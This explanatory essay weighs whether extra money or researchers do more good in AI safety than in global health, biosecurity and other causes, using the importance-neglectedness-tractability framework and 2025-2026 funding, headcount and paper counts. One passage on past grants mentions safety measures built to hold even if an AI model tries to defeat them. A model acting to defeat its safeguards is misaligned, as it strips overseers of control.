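# Does the next dollar or researcher do more good in AI safety than in other causes?

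## How causes are compared by the return on additional effort

AI safety is work meant to reduce catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes both policy and technical research. One part of it, alignment, aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. The money and people that AI safety needs could instead go to other causes, such as malaria control or preparing for the next pandemic.

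A donor deciding where to give $10,000 faces much the same problem as a statistician deciding whether to work for a year at an AI research group or a public-health agency. Both need to estimate how much more good their money or work would do in one cause than in another. Knowing which cause matters most isn't enough. Heart disease matters enormously, for example, but an extra $10,000 changes little beside the billions that governments and drug companies already spend on it.

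### Marginal and average return

Economists call the good done by the next unit of money or labour its marginal return, which can differ greatly from the average return on all the units so far. GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator that directs donations mainly to health programmes in poor countries, illustrates the difference with invented figures for a charity that hands out mosquito nets. The first $1 million pays for nets where malaria is worst and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 a life. A further $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average over the $3 million is about $6,700 a life, but anyone who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

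Each further unit of effort tends to achieve less than the one before, because people take the best opportunities first. This is called diminishing returns. In March 2024, for example, GiveWell funded one malaria medication programme in two places, and estimated the cost of saving a life at around $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. The cost of saving a life also rises over time. According to *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 (in 2025 dollars) during the 2000s, whereas the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. Large organisations have since taken up most of the vaccination work. A field's past successes are therefore an unreliable guide to what an additional dollar will achieve.

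Additional effort usually brings diminishing returns, but 80,000 Hours says returns can rise with size inside a single organisation, or in a field with fewer than 100 people, where an extra colleague may make everyone else more useful.

### The three-factor formula

Nobody can observe the marginal return of a whole cause, so people who compare causes break it into parts they can at least guess at. The usual parts are importance (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how few resources it has) and tractability (how much of the problem more resources would solve). Holden Karnofsky worked out these criteria around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, in posts such as *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013). GiveWell Labs later became the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The effective altruism community's reference entry *ITN framework* credits the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt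 with the formal version of late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* presents that version with "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability.

Each factor is a fraction. As *Against neglectedness* (2017) writes them out:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
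- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three fractions cancels most of the units. "Percentage of the problem solved" is the denominator of the first fraction and the numerator of the second, and "percentage increase in resources" is the denominator of the second and the numerator of the third. The product is the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal return. Someone choosing a job can replace the dollar with a full-time equivalent (FTE), meaning one person's full-time work for a year or the same amount of work divided among several people.

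People estimate tractability, the least intuitive of the three factors, by asking what share of the problem would go away if resources doubled. When 80,000 Hours adopted this definition, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggested that a doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy and perhaps only 1% where it is slow. Gambles count at their expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as solving 10% of it for certain. Measuring by doublings fits the assumption that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of total effort adds the same amount of progress and the marginal return is inversely proportional to total effort.

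Here is the formula at work on two causes. All the numbers are invented.

| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving the whole problem | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Lives saved per percentage point solved | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of the problem that a doubling of resources solves | 20% | 5% |
| Percentage points solved per 1% more resources | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Present yearly spending | $1 billion | $20 million |
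| Increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 5% |
| **Lives saved by the extra $1 million** | **200** | **500** |
| **Cost per life saved** | **$5,000** | **$2,000** |

Multiplying the three factors gives 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 200 lives for Cause A and 2,000 × 0.05 × 5 = 500 for Cause B. Cause B is a fifth the size and four times harder to make progress on, and these two differences alone would make its total 20 times lower. But it has a fiftieth of the money, which raises its total 50-fold, to 2.5 times that of Cause A.

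This result is still a weak reason to move money. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when scores differ by four points or more (a factor of 100 on its scale). It treats a gap of three points (roughly thirtyfold) or fewer as a close call, and Cause B leads by only two and a half. Because the formula multiplies three rough guesses, it can identify very large differences between causes if they exceed the combined error in those guesses, but it is little help with small ones.

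### Why neglectedness alone proves nothing

Because the factors multiply, a very low value for one can outweigh a high value for another. Suppose doubling Cause B's resources would solve 0.5% of the problem instead of 5%. Cause B would be as neglected as before, with a fiftieth of Cause A's funding, but an extra $1 million would save only 50 lives. That is $20,000 per life, four times the cost in Cause A.

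80,000 Hours uses ageing as a real example. Ageing plays some part in almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and only a handful of institutes study how to prevent its causes. But many scientists believe the problem is very hard, which is one reason so few work on it. When a problem is neglected, others may have looked at it and left it alone for a good reason. Neglect is a better sign when the reason for it is bad. Markets and governments tend to provide too little help to people who can neither pay nor vote, and future generations are the extreme case. A donor who values those people more than society does should expect to find good opportunities that others have passed over.

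People disagree about how much weight neglectedness should get. *Against neglectedness* argued that 80,000 Hours gave it too much. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving says that over the past decade it has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it finds hard to judge a few years ahead. It will fund a cause that isn't neglected if the cause is important enough, but it still looks for problems that get little attention relative to need. For example, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research money. That comparison makes tuberculosis research look promising, but a donor would also need an estimate of tractability to predict what another million dollars would discover.

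### Broad problems and narrow budgets

The most common mistake in using the formula is to measure importance for a broad problem but spending for a narrow one. 80,000 Hours warns that both must refer to the same problem, which is easy to forget when the problem is not clearly defined.

Suppose the $20 million for Cause B counts only charities whose stated purpose is to solve it, while hospitals and government laboratories spend another $380 million on work that also helps. Suppose too that the 5% figure describes the effect of doubling all $400 million. An extra $1 million then increases spending by 0.25%, not 5%, and saves 25 lives instead of 500. The first estimate was 20 times too high, even though each number in it was accurate for what it measured.

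We can correct the calculation either by counting all the relevant spending or by counting only direct spending and lowering the tractability figure to match. 80,000 Hours usually prefers the second method because indirect work is hard to measure. If a dollar of direct work does about as much as a dollar of indirect work, doubling the $20 million of direct spending would solve 0.25% of the problem, and the answer is again 25 lives. The error arises only from mixing the two methods, such as by counting only direct spending but using the tractability figure for all spending.

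Estimates of how neglected AI safety is are unusually prone to this error of defining a problem broadly but counting the work on it narrowly. People often say that companies spend vast sums building AI while very few people work on making it safe. The danger they mean covers every catastrophe that advanced AI might cause, but the "very few people" may include only technical researchers motivated by a particular set of worries about the most advanced AI. That count leaves out regulators, public pressure and much of what companies do to make their systems robust and reliable. Some of that work surely does little to prevent catastrophes, so it shouldn't be counted at full value either. AI safety could well still be neglected after a fair count, but the count is needed before drawing that conclusion.

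A related mistake is to define the problem more broadly without revising the tractability estimate. If "AI safety" is taken to mean making the whole long-term future go well, its importance grows enormously, but a donor's money still pays for the same few researchers. Even unlimited technical research probably could not remove every danger from AI, so the estimate should account for the share of the problem that a given kind of work can address.

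The opposite error is also possible. Linda Linsefors's *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) argues that a crowded field can contain an approach that hardly anyone is trying. A total for the whole field hides such an approach, so it should be treated as a separate problem with its own, smaller importance.

### From causes to particular grants and jobs

The formula compares fields, but donors choose between organisations and job-seekers choose between posts. To judge individual grants, funders use a funding bar, the lowest expected return at which they will make a grant. GiveWell compares programmes with cash transfers to very poor people, and since May 2026 it has required them to do at least six times as much good per dollar. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a bar of about one year of healthy life for every $50, worked out mainly for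 global health.

A funder can lower its bar when it expects more money, taking on grants that had fallen just short, and raise it when it finds better opportunities. If enough money arrives without new ideas, the marginal return falls even though the problem has not changed. Coefficient Giving tries to move money between causes until the last dollar in each does roughly equal good, when moving more would no longer help.

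An organisation's room for more funding is how much more money it could spend at or above the bar. This can be small even where the need is great. GiveWell once argued that the core programme of Smile Train, a charity that pays for surgery, lacked skilled surgeons rather than funds. A shortage of grantmakers, who find, assess and recommend grants, can limit a field's room for more funding in the same way.

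Another factor is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a contribution and what would have happened without it. GiveWell gives the example of a donor who sends $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell would have funded anyway. GiveWell then has $50 more for its next choice, mosquito nets, so the gift in effect buys nets. In *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, Abraham Rowe (2025) argues that for organisations that steer other people's giving, what the money would otherwise have paid for often matters more than how much good each dollar does in its new use.

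Jobs work similarly. If the runner-up would have done the work 90% as well (an invented figure), the person hired adds only the remaining 10% in that post, plus whatever good the runner-up does elsewhere. But 80,000 Hours holds that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so a gifted virologist might do best in pandemic prevention even if a dollar does more in AI safety. The effect of a donation doesn't depend on the donor's talents, so the best cause for a donor may not be the best one for a particular worker.

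### The rival causes and two units of measurement

AI safety usually competes for money with global health, animal welfare, biosecurity (preventing and preparing for pandemics, natural or engineered) and nuclear security. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* uses pandemics, animal suffering and lives in the developing world as its standard examples of a cause. GiveWell, which funds global health programs, directed $427 million in 2025 and expects its 2026 grants to approach or exceed $1 billion.

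Global health programmes can be compared by their cost per life saved. GiveWell puts this at $3,500 to $5,500 for its main programmes, averaged over grants from 2022 to 2024. Work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war often aims to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its unit is the cost per basis point, meaning the cost of cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.99%. Animal welfare fits neither unit, and comparing it with the other causes requires a further judgement about how much an animal's suffering matters relative to a person's.

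The two units can be compared if the catastrophe is extinction. With about eight billion people alive, reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth 800,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many at GiveWell's average prices would cost between $2.8 billion and $4.4 billion, although those prices would not hold at that scale. A donor who gives equal weight to everyone now living, and none to future generations, could use that range as a rough upper limit on what to pay for the reduction. The limit would be far higher if the donor also counted the generations that extinction would prevent.

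## How much money and how many people AI safety has now

Judging how neglected AI safety is requires counting the money and people already in it. No statistical office does this, so the available counts come from funders' announcements, a grants platform and a few researchers who have gone through staff pages and conference papers. These counts differ in what they include as AI safety.

### Philanthropic money

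Coefficient Giving is the largest funder by a wide margin. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The description of these totals doesn't mention policy, so they may leave out grants for policy work.

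Some grants also cover more than one year, so the total committed in 2026 will exceed what grantees can spend that year. Coefficient Giving's recent grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical research lab, covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists twelve funders besides Coefficient Giving. Manifund, a grants platform, has its own row in the table. The figures below are as of 1 November 2026, and the last row is their sum.

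| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target in hiring material, since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Its own plan; over $60m reached by August |
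| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Results of its main grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for one grant round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Ten months of grants, scaled up to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10m | €50m pledge, spread over three to seven years |
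| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Ten months of grants, scaled up to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left over from its predecessor |
| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

The 2025 column mostly records grants, while the 2026 column is mostly forecasts. Coefficient Giving's row matters most, and its two figures don't quite measure the same thing. For 2025, Manifund added up the published grants of two funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million), so some of that money went to other risks. For 2026, Manifund used a round $1 billion, which it describes as funding for catastrophic risks. In its own post, Coefficient Giving applies the $1 billion to AI and counts biosecurity separately.

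Coefficient Giving's public grants list is still too incomplete to settle the matter. This autumn it showed about $287 million from the two funds for 2026, but it omitted the Redwood grant and a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The Resolution grant is Coefficient Giving's largest in AI safety so far.

The OpenAI Foundation's row is probably the least reliable. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", and Manifund guessed at $250 million for the full year. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. The programme also covers defences against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people, so not all of it would count as AI safety.

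The estimate for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, depends heavily on the method used. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled that increase to get about $354 million for the year, compared with $200 million in the present table.

Some of the smaller rows are too high because the funder also supports other causes. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also gives to animal welfare out of the same $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Jaan Tallinn and, since this year, Dustin Moskovitz, who is also one of Coefficient Giving's two main funders. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* sorted the 89 organisations the fund recommended in 2025 using their websites, and put 86% of the money in AI and 7% in biosecurity. By that count, the fund's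 2025 row should be about $30 million.

Other money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, put around $2 million into Lightcone Commons and around $0.9 million into its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Manifund doesn't expect such overlaps to change the overall picture much, and the known ones are small compared with $1.85 billion.

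The table also has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. It leaves out the Future of Life Institute's $7.1 million in 2025 grants and the computing power NVIDIA promised in October, which the company values at $250 million over five years. None of these totals includes the wealth that Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged but not yet given.

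The estimate that funding roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026 depends far more on whether Coefficient Giving reaches its $1 billion than on the other funders, since it accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. If every other funder gave only half of what the table expects, the 2026 total would still be about $1.4 billion, or two and a half times that of 2025.

Manifund's database Trace has recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, with dated grants going back to 2007. If the forecasts hold, funding in 2026 alone will be more than half that amount. Manifund warns that an AI system assigned most of Trace's cause labels, and that the totals for funders that don't report their giving are guesses.

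### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the usual source for the field's headcount. It estimates that about 1,100 FTE work in AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was about 400 FTE, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

McAleese searched the web for organisations that work on AI safety, then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. McAleese described the number of full-time equivalent staff (FTE) given for each organisation as "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTE, and the non-technical list has 49 organisations with about 500. The largest entries include the UK AI Security Institute (75 across both lists), the European AI Office (50), Anthropic (40) and the Centre for the Governance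 of AI (40).

This is a count of people at organisations known for AI safety, and readers of the post found errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, not the 10 listed. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. The list counts 25 full-time-equivalent staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list also includes few Chinese groups and misses academics who study AI safety without calling it that.

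One commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions always go up. The 2022 post showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the 2025 post shows more than 100 for the same year. Assuming the pattern would continue, the commenter suggested that the true number of technical researchers was 50% to 100% higher than the current count, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people.

That correction is probably too large. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method. The newer model uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since its founding, so it shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. This inflates the totals for early years but doesn't change the 2025 figure.

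The same shortcut makes the field's growth look slower than it was. McAleese's fitted curves show technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. Growth from 400 to 1,100 people in three years would be about 40% a year, but some of that increase comes from finding organisations that the 2022 list had missed. The true rate is probably between the fitted rates and 40%.

McAleese finished counting in September 2025, before most of this year's money arrived. Several organisations on the list have since expanded quickly. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with 15 FTE in the count, planned in January to grow to more than 30 researchers within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. If the whole field had grown only at McAleese's fitted rates, it would have had about 1,400 FTE by September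 2026, but that is an extrapolation rather than a count.

Funders' staff are another gap in the headcount. McAleese lists 15 full-time equivalents (FTE) at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Manifund estimates that 75 FTE there now work on AI safety, including a share of operations and communications staff. Across all thirteen funders, it estimates about 140.

### Company and government spending

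AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and none of the philanthropic totals include that money. The best way to estimate it is from headcounts. McAleese lists 40 full-time-equivalent technical and governance staff at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind, 25 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. If each costs $600,000 a year in salary and overheads (an illustrative figure), these 110 positions cost $66 million a year.

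That is probably an underestimate, because McAleese tried to count only teams that work full-time on safety and acknowledged that many other employees may work on it part of the time. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. At the same assumed cost per person, 300 people would cost $180 million. Neither sum includes the computing power that safety experiments use.

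*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, using a hand-built table of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, lists government funding of $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million for Canada, $20 million for the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million for Australia. These sums add up to about $309 million over several years, or about $90 million a year if spread evenly from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026. They don't include the European AI Office, which has 50 full-time-equivalent staff.

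Philanthropy is still the larger source of AI safety funding, although governments have gone from almost nothing to a substantial share. The *Genealogy* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but the table doesn't support this, because it counts only individually listed grants and excludes the yearly totals that donors report. It includes about $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, whereas Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025.

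The three kinds of money can't always be separated. The UK institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. Nobody has published how much each put in, so the same money could be counted in the government, company and philanthropic totals. The *Genealogy* also found about $268 million of venture capital in AI safety start-ups. Those investors expect a profit, and most counts leave this money out.

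### Research papers

Counting conference papers measures the field without requiring a list of organisations to look up. One count used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Based on titles and abstracts, it classed 2,328 as AI safety.

| Year | Safety share of accepted papers | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
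|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The safety class covers work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment. The compilers put papers on truthfulness, on reliability and explanation, and on ethics and fairness in separate classes. They give no error rate for the sorting and say the boundaries between these classes are fuzzy.

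*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) made a second count, using a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three on ethics and three on language processing. It defined safety research as work on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The share of papers in that class rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, close to the first count's 0.7% and 6.1%. The agreement gives some reassurance, but both counts used language models to classify abstracts under similar definitions, so they may well share the same mistakes.

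The first count also suggests that McAleese's list misses many researchers. The count's compilers searched the papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. Even allowing for the roughly 10% of affiliations they think they missed, about four in five of this year's safety papers came from people outside the recognised field.

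Those authors can't simply be added to the headcount, because someone who writes one safety paper in a year may spend most of that year on other work. The conferences also leave out reports, blog posts and policy work, which make up much of the field's output.

### How the definition changes the total

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, uses a much looser definition. ETO tried to capture everything "in the ballpark" of AI safety and security, and found about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023. The three-conference count has just 215 papers for 2019 to 2023.

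Most of that gap comes from where each project looked. ETO searched the whole English-language research literature, while the other project covered three selective conferences. ETO's figure is about 2% of all AI research, compared with just under 1% at the conferences over nearly the same years. So the looser definition roughly doubles the share, if the two bodies of work are otherwise alike. Some of the extra articles don't belong in the count. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the project trained its classifier using labelling rules with at least 74% precision, so up to about a quarter of the articles a rule picked out could be mislabelled. ETO says the finished classifier sometimes produces false positives too.

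Adding AI ethics has a similar effect. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were only about safety and 2,959 were only about ethics.

Whether to count ethics papers as safety work is partly a dispute about values. Silva argues that racism against Black people is itself catastrophic, and that anyone who defines safety to exclude it has already decided whose harm matters. But Silva's own data are a reason not to count ethics papers at full value when estimating how much work addresses catastrophic risk from advanced AI, because the two literatures study different things. In Silva's sample, 78% of the ethics papers discuss direct harms to society, but just 11% of the safety papers do.

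The table below puts a narrow and a wide count of each resource side by side.

| | Narrow count | Wide count | What the wide count adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, 2025 | $351m | $720m to $830m | Other funders, company teams, governments |
| People, 2025 | 600 | Several thousand | Policy staff, academics, other company staff |
| Papers, 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 6,442 | AI ethics |

The wide money figure is Manifund's 2025 total plus the $90 million for governments and the illustrative $66 million to $180 million for companies. The wide figure for people, which includes researchers at the major AI companies and universities, is the least certain. It comes from 80,000 Hours, via the wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*.

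These differences directly affect the neglectedness factor. An extra $10 million would have raised the narrow money total for 2025 by 2.8% and the wide one by 1.2% to 1.4%. One extra person adds 0.17% to a field of 600 and 0.03% to a field of 3,000 (an illustrative reading of "several thousand"). Either count works if the tractability estimate uses the same definition of the field.

Using an out-of-date total now causes a larger error in estimates of AI safety funding than choosing a poor definition. Switching from a narrow to a wide definition roughly doubles the 2025 figure, whereas Manifund's total more than triples between 2025 and 2026. It was fair in 2025 to argue that AI safety is neglected because it gets a few hundred million dollars a year, but that figure is now too low by a large factor.

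### What rival causes receive

Biosecurity allows the cleanest comparison, because Coefficient Giving reports it alongside AI safety.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety: Coefficient Giving | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
| AI safety: thirteen funders | – | $566m | $1.85bn expected |
| Biosecurity: Coefficient Giving | $30m | $65m | Over $150m by September |
| Global health: GiveWell | – | $427m | About $1bn expected |

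Coefficient Giving committed between five and six times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. Its commitments to both grew quickly and at similar rates. If biosecurity was the more neglected of the two a couple of years ago, at least within this funder's portfolio, it still is.

The global health row is much less comparable, because GiveWell is one organisation and governments spend far more than it does on vaccines, malaria control and clinics. Comparing its $427 million with the $566 million for AI safety would repeat the mistake of counting a narrow budget for a broad problem. The row does show that AI safety, a minor item in philanthropy a few years ago, now attracts more money than GiveWell directs in grants.

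Grant databases tend to run behind, so this year's public lists of AI safety grants will probably grow. Before the end of 2025, a reader of *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update* (2025), a compilation of grants linked to effective altruism, pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, $155 million more than the compilation listed. GiveWell's final total was even higher.

Funding figures for farmed animal welfare and nuclear security are less complete. Coefficient Giving says it is significantly increasing its grants for farm animals this year but doesn't give an amount. Longview runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy but publishes no total for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2 million to $4 million for an animal welfare round in 2026, about a twentieth of what it recommended in its main round.

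Coefficient Giving has begun to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in companies that its policy grants might affect. Manifund reports that, according to the foundation's website, Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The money first funds work on AI or biosecurity, and may later pay for mosquito nets if the shares have any value.

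## The case that AI safety still gives the highest return

Many people in AI safety think the next dollar still does more good there than in any other cause, even though the field's funding has roughly tripled in a year, which should have lowered the return. They argue that advanced AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless, that the field is tiny relative to that danger, and that past grants have changed how governments and companies test and control AI.

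### Extreme stakes and a small field

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* states this view most plainly. Its top three problems, nearly tied, are losing control of advanced AI, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. By its count, only about 1,000 people do research on alignment and control, and only tens work directly on AI and the concentration of power. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts the number working on the most important AI risks at a few thousand. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000.

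80,000 Hours thinks work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as effective as work on global health. Its reasoning, given in a footnote, is that if the two problems are about the same size, AI risk gets 1% as much money, and returns are logarithmic, then the next dollar does 100 times as much good on AI. By 80,000 Hours' estimates, the assumption of equal size is cautious. A 10% chance of everyone dying equates to about 800 million expected deaths, or 80 years' worth of deaths in poorer countries from illnesses that are cheap to prevent or manage.

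But a 100-fold advantage is too high for a donor choosing between the two causes today. The footnote compares AI risk with global health as a whole, while a careful donor would pick the best health programmes. 80,000 Hours thinks those have perhaps five times as much impact, which cuts the advantage to 20-fold. It also put spending on AI alignment and control at no more than $1 billion a year, but philanthropists alone may give AI safety $1.85 billion in 2026. If returns are logarithmic, that cuts the advantage further, to about 11-fold.

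The calculation also assumes that doubling the money would solve the same share of both problems. 80,000 Hours admits that progress on AI risk is much harder to detect than progress in global health. If a doubling solved only one-eleventh the share of the AI problem that it solved in global health, an extra dollar would do equal good in either cause, unless AI risk is the larger problem.

The expected benefit of AI safety work depends on whose forecast of the risk we use. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. It also cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. The expected benefit is about eight times larger using the experts' estimate than using the forecasters'.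 80,000 Hours expects that both estimates would be higher now because of AI progress since 2022.

80,000 Hours' ranking also depends on other assumptions, which it sets out on its current list of problems. If AI that matches people at most valuable intellectual work could arrive by 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay on top even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Global health might come first for someone who doubts that AI will transform the world, cares less about existential risk and future generations, prefers surer results and gives animals no weight. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI, so it hasn't tested its ranking against this year's best opportunities in other causes.

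### Why the spending ratio proves little

People who think AI safety is underfunded often compare it with spending on making AI more powerful. 80,000 Hours compares the 1,000 researchers working on AI safety with the hundreds of billions of dollars that go into building more powerful AI each year. If that spending is $300 billion (an illustrative figure), it is about 160 times the philanthropic money expected for AI safety in 2026.

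This ratio doesn't measure what the next dollar of safety work will achieve. It would be just as high if safety research didn't work at all. If companies doubled their spending on data centres, the ratio would double to about 320, but another safety researcher would be no better at finding flaws in a model. The new data centres might make a catastrophe more likely or bring it closer, which would make the problem more important, but a donor would need to estimate that effect directly.

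The ratio of capabilities work to alignment and control work also depends heavily on the unit. 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on the most advanced AI, so there are fewer than 10 capabilities researchers for each one working on alignment and control.

The imbalance is better evidence of why the field is small. AI companies earn money from capable products, face pressure to release them quickly, and bear only part of the risk they create. They will probably pay for less safety work than society needs, which is one of the more promising reasons for a problem to be neglected.

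### What past grants achieved

One source of evidence that AI safety work achieves something is the record of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes what the funder's grants produced over ten years. The post argues that the field is still underfunded and that new donors can do an unusual amount of good in it. It doesn't claim that AI safety beats every other cause, and Coefficient Giving funds several.

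Some of the grants paid for work that measures what AI can do. Cybench, built with Percy Liang at Stanford, has become a standard test of how well a model can hack, and developers and government institutes use it before a model's release. LAB-Bench serves the same purpose for dangerous biology. Epoch AI's data on AI progress has appeared in the UK government's work and in the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

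Other grants paid for safeguards. Redwood Research pioneered safety measures meant to keep working even if a model tries to defeat them, and the UK AI Security Institute now also works on them. The Center for a New American Security and RAND, two American think tanks, studied how to build controls into AI chips and how to stop thieves from copying a model. Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, began as a nonprofit and is now a start-up with private backing.

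A third group of grants funded training. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. BlueDot's courses have trained more than 4,500 people.

Cybench and Redwood are the best evidence here, because outside bodies with their own experts chose to use the work. The training figures are weaker evidence. MATS doesn't say how many of its alumni would have entered the field anyway. BlueDot's 4,500 students are about four times McAleese's headcount for the field, so most of them can't have taken full-time jobs at the organisations he counted. The post also selects successes, without listing failed grants or estimating how much any of the successes reduced the risk of catastrophe.

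They are also past successes, and the early grants in a field tend to be the best ones. Coefficient Giving argues that good opportunities have multiplied because more capable AI gives safety researchers better tools, more qualified people want to do the work, and politicians are more willing to listen. It admits that it was slow to act on the better tools and had to catch up. If the supply of good projects grew as fast as the money, returns need not have fallen. This is the most plausible way for the case to hold despite a tripling of budgets, but Coefficient Giving made the argument in October 2025, before most of the new money arrived.

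### Grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective

According to the same post, Coefficient Giving can typically point donors who ask for advice to AI safety grants that it believes are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner.

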